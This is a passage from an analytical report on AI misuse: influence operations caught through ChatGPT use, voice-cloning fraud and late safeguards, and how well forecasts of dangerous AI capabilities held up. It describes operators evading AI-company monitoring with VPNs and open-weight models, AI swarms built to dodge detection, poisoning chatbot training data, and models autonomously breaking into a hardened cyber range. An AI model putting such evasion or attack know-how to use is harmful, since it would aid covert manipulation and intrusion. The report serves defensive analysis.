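An AI company can see how operators work. The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and those reports revealed the fake think tank, staff pay and plans for hoaxes. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so they connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. Linvill thinks they were using AI as a shortcut, like many office workers, and that doing so helped get them caught.

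But OpenAI saw the models creating campaign material in only a minority of cases. Banning these accounts therefore exposed the operation's plans and took away a tool it used for paperwork, but the operators could still run the think tank.

A social media platform sees what accounts do in public and some of what their owners want to hide, such as login addresses, shared devices and payments. It can look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, such as 50 accounts that repeatedly share the same link within a minute. The platform usually doesn't know who wrote the posts or why. In the Iranian case, a platform's transparency settings showed that at least one account for an invented Western journalist was posting from Iran.

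One company usually sees only part of an influence operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors rarely keep to one platform and may use several AI models for different steps, which limits the value of a refusal. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same person asked it to edit status reports on a much wider set of covert operations, so the refusal didn't end the work.

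Detection also has to avoid silencing real people, since activists who agree to post at noon can look very much like a network of bots. Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, of which 10,000 belong to covert operations. A detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 0.1% of real accounts will flag 9,000 fakes and about 100,000 real accounts. About one flagged account in 12 would be fake, so the platform can't safely remove accounts on this signal alone.

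OpenAI says its investigators look for deception and hidden coordination rather than political views. That is the right test, but outsiders have to trust the company to apply it. Operators can also turn removal systems against their critics. The Chinese operation ran thousands of fake accounts, some of which reported dissidents to platforms for supposed violations, according to MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026). Removing reported accounts faster may therefore help the censors.

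### What takedowns achieve

OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, or about one a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Platforms deal with larger numbers of accounts; in early 2025, Meta removed 658 Facebook accounts and 14 pages from a single network targeting Romania.

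Operators often come back after takedowns. Google disrupted more than 50,000 instances of activity by a pro-China network it calls Dragonbridge in 2022, and more than 65,000 in 2023, but the network kept producing content. In 2022, more than 80% of its videos had fewer than 100 views. Frequent removal may have helped keep the audience small, but the videos may also have been too dull to attract viewers.

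Companies seldom publish how long a network takes to return, but a simple calculation shows why it matters. The number of fake accounts active at any time is about the number operators create each day times the number of days each one lasts. If they create 100 a day and each lasts 10 days, about 1,000 are active. If AI lets them create 300 a day, the platform has to remove each one within about three days to keep the total at 1,000. Early removal also leaves an account less time to collect real followers. Operators can avoid the wait for followers by taking over old accounts. OpenAI suspected that one operation's news account on X, which had 17,000 followers, had been compromised and repurposed.

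An AI company's ban leaves an operation's websites and posts online. In August, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) that it had banned the accounts promoting the Burke Institute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* found that the institute's website was still publishing new material afterward and still claimed a partnership with the UN children's agency UNICEF, which UNICEF denied. The Iranian persona's posts were still up in the community section of the American site Daily Kos when NPR reported on them. The earliest of the Iranian articles dated from July 2025, about 15 months before OpenAI's disclosure.

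Exposing the operations publicly may do more to contain them than banning their accounts. Editors now know seven names to reject, and the think tank's employees in Latin America can find out whom they work for. The Middle East Monitor, which had published some of the Iranian articles, told NPR that it was reviewing how it handles submissions.

### Why outsiders should check the reports

Influence operators and OpenAI both have reasons to exaggerate. The Russian operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, and the Iranian ones measured their own reach with a deceptive calculation. OpenAI was right not to accept these claims without checking them, but its own reports need checking too. It did not disclose how many accounts it banned in October or who ultimately ran the operations. Nimmo, who devised the scale, is now principal investigator at OpenAI and wrote its June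 report, so he is rating operations that his own employer disrupted. Outsiders can't easily reproduce his ratings without the underlying data.

OpenAI also has an interest in some of the subjects of the campaigns it reports. One campaign in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) opposed American data centers, which OpenAI wants to build. CyberScoop notes this conflict but adds that OpenAI does not claim in the report that foreign propaganda is driving American opposition to data centers. Still, a careless reader could take the report as evidence that the opponents are foreign agents.

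The biggest omission is the number of operations that nobody caught, which no company can count by itself. Outside researchers could help estimate it. Suppose OpenAI exposes 30 operations, researchers find 20 without its help, and six appear on both lists. OpenAI then caught six of the researchers' 20, or 30%. If it caught the same share of all operations, there were about 100 in total. The true number would probably be higher, because careless operations are more likely to appear on both lists. To make this estimate, researchers need access to the data so they can search for themselves.

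### Where monitoring can't reach

Operators can avoid AI companies' monitoring and account bans by running open-weight models on their own computers. In hacking, leading companies' models have been four to seven months ahead of open-weight models. They probably have no such lead in propaganda, because freely available models have been able to write a convincing comment for years. Many operators still use ChatGPT, probably because it is convenient. Those who get caught may therefore be the less careful ones, and a list of bans can't show how many operators have switched to open-weight models.

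Private conversations leave little public trace. In experiments, chats with AI have shifted even deeply held beliefs, and a fake persona could hold such a chat by direct message. If the persona runs on an open-weight model and the messages are encrypted, only the recipient can report it. Scanning everyone's private messages would close this gap, but most democracies would find the loss of privacy hard to justify. Schroeder and colleagues expect mistrust of public posts to push more people into closed groups, where manipulation would be harder to study.

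Finally, the US government has cut back its efforts to find covert operations. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, and the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation that April. Supporters of these cuts argued that the work had turned into pressure on platforms to censor Americans. Platforms can still act without the government, but they lose warnings based on intelligence they can't collect themselves.

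Reduced access to platform data probably harms takedowns more than the end of Meta's fact-checking program in the United States, announced in January 2025, because fact-checkers judge whether posts are true, while takedown teams look for fake accounts. X ended free access to its data for most researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how posts spread, in 2024. By contrast, the European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

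### Would AI swarms defeat takedowns?

Schroeder and colleagues, whose article appeared in *Science* in January 2026, warn of a more capable kind of operation. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

- keep persistent identities and memories;
- pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content;
- adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond;
- need little human oversight;
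- can work across several platforms.

Such a swarm would be harder to detect because its accounts could use different slang, post at different times and disagree about minor matters while pushing the same claim. They could also test many versions of a message and keep whichever got the best response. People tend to judge what is normal by what others seem to think, so a few hundred apparently independent accounts might make a fringe view look popular.

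The article separates documented trends from projections and presents its harms as conditional. The operation that Anthropic described in 2025 had persistent personas, shared goals and accounts on two platforms, but its clients chose the messages and none of its posts went viral. *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, a companion essay by Marcus, one of the article's 22 authors, cites leaked documents about GoLaxy, which it describes as an AI-driven system for collecting data, profiling people and running personas. Such documents are evidence of an intention to build a swarm, which is weaker than evidence that a swarm has changed opinions.

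*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) develops the idea by treating swarms as a matter of degree and including operations run jointly by humans and AI. Its cases are Mali and Ethiopia, and it considers how scarce training data in African languages may affect both attackers and defenders. A propagandist's model might write poor Amharic, while a platform's detector might barely work on Amharic text.

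The main doubt about swarms is that better-written posts won't help much if operations fail because nobody follows their accounts. Schroeder and colleagues reply that agents could join communities, win followers over months, then use the trust they had earned. There is some evidence that people would not notice. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments in a Reddit debating forum, and the members learned of it only after the researchers told the moderators in 2025. But the forum exists for strangers to argue with one another, so it is unusually easy to join. Long-lived accounts also give a platform more time to collect evidence about who controls them.

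A swarm could even work without human readers. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda that copies articles across hundreds of websites with few visitors. They believe its main purpose is to get AI companies to collect the text, so that chatbots trained on it repeat its claims. Removing social media accounts would not stop this, and AI developers would have to filter their training data.

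### What could supplement takedowns?

Schroeder and colleagues see defense as an arms race in which the aim is to make manipulation take more resources and be easier to discover. One way to compare the alternatives is to ask what each would have done about the operations OpenAI exposed in October.

Identity checks would have made it harder for the Iranian operators to create social media accounts. A platform could require proof that a real person stands behind each account, or charge a small subscription. These checks would have been less effective against the Russian think tank, which had real employees. Millions of people also have no official identification. Collecting fingerprints or face scans creates its own privacy risks, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Dissidents and whistleblowers may be in danger if a platform knows their names. Schroeder and colleagues suggest a compromise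 in which users verify themselves but post anonymously. This would work only if nobody could later connect users' identities to their posts, and an operator could still pay real people to verify accounts.

Access to platform data would let independent researchers search for operations that companies had missed or chosen not to disclose. It might have exposed the Iranian comments sooner, but probably not the emails to editors. Researchers could also check how many real users a platform removes by mistake, which would be useful to people worried about censorship. The privacy objection is serious, since the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused Facebook data collected through a researcher's app. Schroeder and colleagues recommend secure environments in which approved researchers can analyze limited data without exporting it. Governments should not be the only ones choosing the researchers,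 because they might exclude their critics.

Provenance labels record where content came from, for example through a signed file attached to a photograph. They could help a newsroom check a supposedly leaked recording, such as the one from Bolivia. But they don't prove that unlabeled content is fake, and people can strip many of them by copying the file. Text is even harder to label reliably. The Iranian articles would have lost any attached label as soon as someone pasted them into an email, and open-weight models don't have to add one. A detailed record could also identify someone who filmed police abuse, so that person should be able to leave out their name and location. Mandatory labels on all AI-assisted writing would stigmatize people who use AI to write in a second language.

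Limits on persuasive training would restrict how far developers optimize a model to change people's minds. Schroeder and colleagues want leading companies to put their models through standard persuasion tests, which would at least measure how persuasive the models are. A ban on persuasive training would be harder to defend, because charities and health agencies also need to persuade people, and a regulator would have to decide which persuasion is acceptable. A ban would also miss anyone who trains an open-weight model, and Hackenburg and colleagues found in a 2025 experiment that extra training could raise a model's persuasiveness by as much as 51%. Neither operation from October seems to have depended on unusual persuasive skill.

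Editorial checks on new contributors would have addressed the most successful part of the Iranian campaign. An outlet could hold a video call with each one and ask a former editor to vouch for them. This might take an hour, and small outlets have little staff time, but it would affect only people who want to be published, so everyone else could remain anonymous online. Reporters in repressive countries who need pseudonyms could still use them, because an editor can know a writer's identity without printing it. Video calls will become less reliable as fake faces and voices improve, so a reference from someone the editor already knows may be the better check.

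## Why did safeguards against voice-cloning fraud fall behind?

Safeguards against voice-cloning fraud fell behind mainly because the companies best placed to stop the fraud lost little when it succeeded. Some safeguards could have been ready within weeks, but few of those companies had a strong reason to start early. Voice cloning is a useful test of the idea of matching safeguards to how fast a capability grows, because the capability has already spread and most of the dates are on record.

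### How good did the clones become?

Cloning software analyzes a recording of someone's speech and reads any text in a similar voice. An early warning came in 2019, when the insurer Euler Hermes reported that a criminal had taken about $243,000 from a British energy company by imitating an executive's voice, apparently with AI. In January 2023, Microsoft researchers described a system that needed only three seconds of speech. They didn't release it, but another company, ElevenLabs, opened a cloning service to the public that month.

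A year later, tens of thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a call in which a fake President Biden told them not to vote in the state's primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that a magician made the recording for $150, using a service that cost as little as $5 a month. By then, neither the price nor the amount of speech needed to clone a voice could fall much further. In July 2026, another service charged $19 a month and needed between 5 and 60 seconds of speech, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026).

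Barrington and colleagues also tested how well listeners could tell cloned voices from real ones, using ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 Americans. In the first experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without knowing that some voices were AI-generated. The typical listener answered "same" every time when both clips were real recordings of one person, and for 83% of the pairs when one clip was a clone. For two different people with similar voices, the figure was 11%.

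In the second experiment, 300 other people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real. They correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In earlier experiments with less advanced clones, accuracy was 70% to 80%.

Suppose a grandmother gets a call and thinks it equally likely that she is hearing her grandson or a clone. If she is as accurate as these listeners and decides that the voice is real, the chance that it is a clone is still

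$$\frac{0.392}{0.392 + 0.674} \approx 37\%$$

She might do better than the listeners in the experiment, because she knows her grandson's voice and can ask the caller questions. Most of the clips lasted only a few seconds, and listeners did better with longer and unscripted ones. But they were concentrating on the voice, while she would be frightened and thinking about the emergency.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found even less difference between clones and real voices. The researchers made 40 clones, each from about four minutes of speech, and played them and the 40 real voices to 50 British listeners. The listeners labeled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices as human, a difference small enough to be chance. However, the researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, which may have made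 the real people sound less human.

Training people to recognize cloned voices may not help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to cloned voices but did not make them better at identifying the clones.

The newest experiment, *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), is less discouraging. It collected judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. When listeners heard a clone paired with a real recording of the same speaker, they thought they were hearing different people 41% of the time. That is about twice the rate in Barrington's experiment, but it doesn't show that listeners are improving, because the speakers and the method were different. A criminal who can call hundreds of people also doesn't need to convince all of them.

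### What did governments and companies do?

The table counts from January 2023, when ElevenLabs opened its service.

| Response | Date | Months after January 2023 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller authentication by large US phone companies | June 2021 | 19 months before | Whether the voice is real |
| US ruling on AI voices in robocalls | February 2024 | 13 | Criminals who ignore the law |
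| US rule against impersonating governments and businesses | April 2024 | 15 | Impersonating a relative |
| Winners of the US voice-cloning challenge | April 2024 | 15 | Any duty to use the winning ideas |
| British rules on refunds and payment delays | October 2024 | 21 | Cryptocurrency payments |
| Consent checks at cloning services | Still incomplete in July 2026 | More than 42 | Open-source tools |

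Caller authentication came early, but it checks whether a caller has the right to use the number displayed, not whether the voice is real. It also depends on phone companies to check honestly. Lingo Telecom, which carried the fake Biden calls, gave them the highest rating although the callers were using someone else's number. It later paid a $1 million fine.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, released its ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), 18 days after those calls. It had already opened an inquiry in November 2023, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024). It could move this fast because it only had to interpret a 1991 law on calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice".

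The ruling restricted AI voices in robocalls but did not ban them, although the FCC's news release (2024) announced that it had made them illegal. The law firm Wiley explains in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) that such calls face the same restrictions as other calls with artificial voices. Telemarketers, for example, need the recipient's written consent, according to Inside Global Tech (2024). The ruling helps the authorities punish companies and callers within their reach, but it does little to deter scammers abroad, who are already breaking the law against fraud.

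The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, held a contest for ideas to combat voice-cloning fraud. The winning entries included software to detect synthetic speech during a call, a way to distort recordings so that they are harder to clone, and a microphone that confirms a human is speaking. These ideas can't protect many people until phone makers or phone companies adopt them.

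The FTC's rule against impersonation has had more practical effect. By June 2026, the agency had brought a dozen cases and obtained more than $70 million for victims. But the rule covers only people who pose as a government agency or a business. In its *Petition to the FTC and state Attorneys General* (2025), the nonprofit Consumer Reports urged the FTC to finish a rule against impersonating individuals, which would cover a caller who poses as someone's grandson.

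Some banks made the problem worse by using customers' voices as passwords. In February 2023, a Vice reporter used a clone of his own voice to get into his account at Lloyds Bank. In November 2024, a BBC reporter got past the voice checks at two other British banks. A bank can switch off such a check for all its customers at once, so technical difficulty doesn't explain why some banks still relied on voice checks 21 months after the Vice report.

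### How well did cloning services protect people?

In March 2025, Consumer Reports published a test of six voice-cloning services, in which staff tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing audio. The organization concluded in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* that four of the services had failed to take basic steps against unauthorized cloning. Those four only required the user to tick a box or make a similar statement, according to IT Brew (2025). NBC Miami reports that the testers easily got around the fifth service's check and found the sixth's only somewhat effective. Four of the six services asked only for a name and an email address to open an account, according to Claburn in The Register.

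Consumer Reports wanted companies to add a technical check that the speaker had consented. More than a year later, the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, retested one of the four weakest services. It found that the service still did not reliably verify consent and would read out scripts from known scams, including a plea for bail money from a supposed grandchild. These findings come from a draft complaint asking for legal action, so they give only one side.

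### How much money have people lost to cloned voices?

Nobody knows why safeguards against voice-cloning fraud fell behind. The best starting point is the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. It lists 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with $893 million in losses, out of $20.9 billion for all internet crime. About 71% of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, which may have used a celebrity's cloned voice, a fake video or only a chatbot.

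The category closest to voice cloning is the "distress" scam, in which a caller imitates a loved one in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these scams, or about one dollar in 4,000 of all reported losses. The FBI doesn't specify whether every caller used a clone. Businesses lost another $30 million to AI-related scams involving fake payment requests, but many of those may have used only AI-written emails.

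These figures are probably too low, because victims who believed the voice may never learn that it was fake. The FBI suspects that many victims of investment scams don't realize how far AI was involved. It cites the gap between the $632 million in AI-related losses and total losses of more than $8 billion, but this is weak evidence, since investment scams worked well before AI. The FBI's report was its first annual report to include AI-assisted crime, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

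The FTC's figures are larger but even less informative about cloning. The FTC (2026) received more than a million reports of imposter scams in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion, up nearly 20% in a year. It has no separate figure for cloned voices, and part of the increase in reports came from text messages about unpaid road tolls.

Criminals also ran distress scams long before they could clone voices, relying on panic and a bad phone line. The uplift from cloning is therefore the extra money they now take, which no one seems to have measured. If that amount is small, the slow response did less damage than the listening tests suggest.

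### Why did the safeguards come so late?

The usual explanation is that voice cloning can't be controlled at any single point. Many small companies sell it, and anyone can run open-source tools without a company's permission. Barrington and colleagues make this point about watermarks, which are inaudible signals that software could use to recognize AI speech. If some services didn't add them, criminals would switch to those services.

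This explains why consent checks could never have solved the whole problem, but not why companies failed to add them. The better explanation is that, although each company could have reduced the harm, it would have borne the cost itself while most of the benefit went to other companies' customers. A cloning service earns the same subscription from a scammer as from an audiobook producer, and stricter checks would annoy the producer. American banks generally have to refund money that a thief takes without the customer's permission, but not money that the customer was tricked into sending.

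Better growth forecasts would not have changed this. Once the public could buy convincing clones, almost no adaptation buffer remained. The 2019 case had given almost four years' warning, longer than any safeguard in the table should have needed.

Since October 7, 2024, British banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to most victims who were tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. Both banks now have a reason to stop a suspicious payment, whether or not the caller used AI. The prospect of a refund probably won't make customers careless, as critics worry it will, because few people would risk a long dispute with their bank.

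### Which defenses work even if the clone is perfect?

Calling back on a known number is the simplest defense. Someone who gets an urgent call from a supposed relative or bank hangs up and dials the relative's usual number or the number on the back of their bank card. The FTC gives similar advice about messages demanding tolls. Nobody has to judge the voice, so this will work just as well against better clones. But the victim has to remember to do it while a convincing caller begs them to stay on the line, and the real relative may not pick up.

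Payment delays help because they don't rely on the victim to stay calm. Since late October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before, which gives the bank time to call the customer or a relative time to find out. Some legitimate payments also arrive late, so banks have to limit delays to payments that look unusual, such as a large first transfer to a new recipient.

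One case in the FBI's report shows how such a check can work without anyone having to detect a fake voice or email. In April 2025, fake payment instructions led a city government office in Oregon to send more than $6 million to a fraudster's account. The FBI had asked the receiving bank to freeze that account a month earlier, so the bank asked the sending bank to confirm the instructions. They turned out to be fraudulent, and the sending bank recalled the money.

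The FBI tried to freeze stolen transfers in 3,900 incidents in 2025 and saved $679 million, or 58% of the money involved. That rate applies to cases that victims reported in time and with enough detail to act on. The amount saved was only about 3% of all losses reported to the center.

Delays and freezes work best on bank transfers, which accounted for the largest reported fraud losses in 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. Cryptocurrency payments came second and are hard to reverse. They accounted for at least 74% of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI. A bank can still help if the victim has to move money out of an account to buy cryptocurrency.

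Automatic detection of cloned voices would help, but only if it were extremely accurate. Fraudulent calls are rare, so even a small error rate would produce far more false warnings than real ones, and people would soon ignore them all. Detecting fake social media accounts poses the same problem. Barrington and colleagues add that monitoring live calls raises serious privacy concerns.

### Which lessons apply to other fields?

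The most useful lesson is to look for safeguards that work even when no one can tell that AI was involved. Calling the person back can stop fraud even if the voice clone is convincing, just as a respirator can protect its wearer from a virus no one has identified. Similarly, limiting what each password can open reduces the damage from hacking even if no one notices that a password was stolen.

The lesson about costs also applies to DNA screening, where a supplier saves money by skipping the checks while the public bears the risk. The new American policy works somewhat like the British refund rules, because it gives at least some suppliers a financial reason to be careful.

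Fraud also shows that the best place to stop misuse may be far from the AI model. Voice-cloning tools are widely available, but most stolen money still has to pass through a bank or a cryptocurrency exchange. DNA suppliers play a similar role in biology. Both safeguards weaken when attackers find a way around them, such as moving money in cryptocurrency or making DNA on a benchtop synthesizer.

The main difference between fraud and a pandemic is that a late response to fraud can be good enough. Fraud consists of many separate crimes, so banks can learn from the first thousand and refund some of the victims. A country has no such series of small pandemics to learn from, and deaths can't be reversed. Fraud also takes far fewer steps than a biological attack, so how quickly criminals began using cloned voices is a poor guide to how soon novices could misuse biology models.

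## How accurate have forecasts of dangerous capabilities been?

Forecasts of dangerous capabilities have not been very accurate. Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve at hacking and at written biology tests, and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory or sway elections. This pattern is tentative because only a handful of forecasts gave a number or a date that can now be checked.

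### Hacking: too slow

AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, a hardened simulated company network that it spent five months designing, building and securing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra had solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

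Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes a test in which models started on a machine connected to the network, with no login details. They had to get the hash of an administrator's password in the research section, which an attacker can often use in place of the password. AISI gave them no hints. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

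Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the models ran without their safeguards. In addition, no person or AI system watched the network or responded to the break-in, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation.

The forecast is harder to judge because AISI misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The network they solved was therefore easier than AISI intended. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the improvement between models looks real, but the intended version might have gone unsolved for longer. AISI plans to test the next version from both outside and inside the network, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The results may also understate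 what the models can do. AISI calls them "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post reports, and notes that a bigger budget or a human guide could improve them.

Part of AISI's error was misjudging what existing models could already do. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which could solve the network, in September, about two months before AISI ran the test.

Progress in hacking had outpaced AISI's forecasts throughout the year, even though AISI repeatedly raised them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report. AISI's estimate of the doubling time had already fallen from eight months to under five.

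Other forecasters also underestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* grades 421 people who had predicted what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Half of them expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they were not skeptics. When they made their forecasts, the best score on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, was 35%. The median forecast was that it would reach 62%, but it reached 82%. Some forecasters had ignored the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

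### Biology: too slow on paper, too fast in the laboratory

In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters about the risk from AI. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

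Most survey participants expected AI models to match such a team only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 already did when FRI and SecureBio tested it in April 2025, months after the survey. By a stricter comparison, models may not have matched the team until about a year later, but even then the forecast date was at least four years too late.

The experts also expected safeguards to work well. Their median estimate of the annual risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if leading models also stayed closed, companies protected them against jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards), and major economies required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures would remove about 90% of the risk added by AI. But those conditions do not hold, because several of the strongest models are open-weight and the new American screening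 policy leaves out private buyers. Nobody can check the estimate, because it describes a hypothetical world.

Forecasts of practical ability were wrong in the opposite direction. Before the results of the 2025 novice laboratory trial came out, FRI asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares the predictions with the outcome. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

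| Group | Predicted success without AI | Predicted success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial was small, so some of the gap could be due to chance. Five of 76 people succeeded without AI, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 15%, which includes the overall forecast of 12%. Four of 77 succeeded with AI, which gives a range of about 1% to 13%. The forecast of 27% is well above that range, and the superforecasters' 16% is also above it. The researchers who ran the trial had also overestimated success, planning for 40%.

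Specialist knowledge of viruses did not make forecasts more accurate, though 17 virologists are too few to support a firm ranking. Perhaps they underestimated how hard their routine work is for a beginner. But superforecasters aren't always more accurate than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in an earlier institute tournament, superforecasters gave probabilities of 7% to 20% to the scores that AI went on to reach on three general benchmarks, while subject experts gave 21% to 44%. The superforecasters' caution made them less accurate when AI improved quickly and more accurate when novices did badly.

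The 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's review gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of biological and related risks from medium to high in 2025, and OpenAI did. Epoch AI treats this as an underestimate of how much AI helps non-experts. That is doubtful, because events with a 30% chance happen fairly often and OpenAI first applied the higher rating as a precaution. Unlike the trial, which measured what people could do, the rating reflects a company's judgment about risk.

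Forecasts of an actual epidemic are nearly impossible to grade. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic would be about 97% if the annual risk were 0.3%, and about 86% if it were 1.5%, so a decade without one would be weak evidence about which estimate was right. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds little evidence on whether experts or generalists are better at such long-range questions.

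The two FRI surveys also suggest that planners should be wary of estimates of how dangerous the world will be once AI passes a particular test. The first group's median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched top virologists. The second group made its forecasts after o3 had done so, yet its median estimate for 2028 was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% once the trial results were known. The groups were made up of different people, so the comparison is rough.

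### Elections: warnings that ran ahead of the evidence

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's annual survey of experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years, and its report cited the many elections due in that period. In an Elon University poll that spring, 78% of American adults thought someone would probably abuse AI to affect the outcome of the presidential election. They had some reason to worry, since New Hampshire voters had already received the fake Biden calls. A fake recording of a party leader discussing vote-rigging had also spread two days before Slovakia's September 2023 election, which his party lost.

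Later reviews found little sign that deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos made with AI) had decided any election. Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had identified around that year's major elections. Meta has an interest in reporting a low figure, but independent researchers reached similar conclusions. Britain's Alan Turing Institute found 27 viral cases of AI-generated content in the British, French and European Parliament elections, and no clear evidence that they had changed the results.

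Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University looked at 78 uses of AI in elections around the world and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone. For the other half, they argued that people could have made similar material cheaply without AI, for example by putting a misleading caption on a real video.

These reviews can't rule out a small effect. A close election can be decided by less than one percentage point, and no survey could trace a shift that small to a single video. The Turing researchers warned that they had too little data on how voters responded. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after the intelligence services described a coordinated campaign on TikTok, but the main allegation concerned networks of accounts rather than deepfakes.

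Most of the warnings gave no probability or measure of success, so they can't be graded as strictly as the biology forecasts. In a rare numerical forecast about persuasion, Epoch AI's forecasters gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its persuasion risk rating in 2025, but OpenAI dropped the category that April.

### Why forecasts go wrong

Some tests run out of hard tasks, as AISI's earlier hacking test did. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on short network attack exercises and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. On Zero Energy, one of these models always failed and the other always succeeded, a much larger difference than those scores would have led a forecaster to expect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model also scored 100% on ExploitBench, so that test can't measure any later improvement. Success rates on Zero Energy no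 longer distinguish the two Astra models either, although time and cost still do.

Steady progress can also look like a sudden jump. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, a model must get every one right, and the steps are independent. The chance of completing the attack at three levels of reliability is

$$0.80^{20} \approx 1\%, \qquad 0.95^{20} \approx 36\%, \qquad 0.99^{20} \approx 82\%$$

Gradual improvement on single steps would look like almost no progress and then a leap to a researcher who watched only completed attacks. The formula is only a rough guide because real models can retry a failed step, but it suggests that planners should track partial progress as well as full successes.

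Trends estimated from only a few models are unstable. Suppose the best model's time horizon rises from one hour to eight hours in a year, which is three doublings, or one every four months. If the last measurement could be off by a factor of two either way, the true number of doublings is between two and four, and the doubling time is between three and six months. A threshold four doublings away could then be reached in anywhere from 12 to 24 months.

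Forecasters also start from old figures. When some people answered the 2025 survey, its reference score for a coding benchmark was 55%, but a new OpenAI model had already reached 71.7%. The virology experts and AISI had the same problem. They expected changes in years or months that were already close or had already happened.

The most serious mistake is treating a test score as a forecast of harm. The election warnings were right that convincing fakes would become easy to make, but the fakes don't seem to have changed many votes. In hacking, harm has followed capability more quickly. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

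### What accuracy can planners assume?

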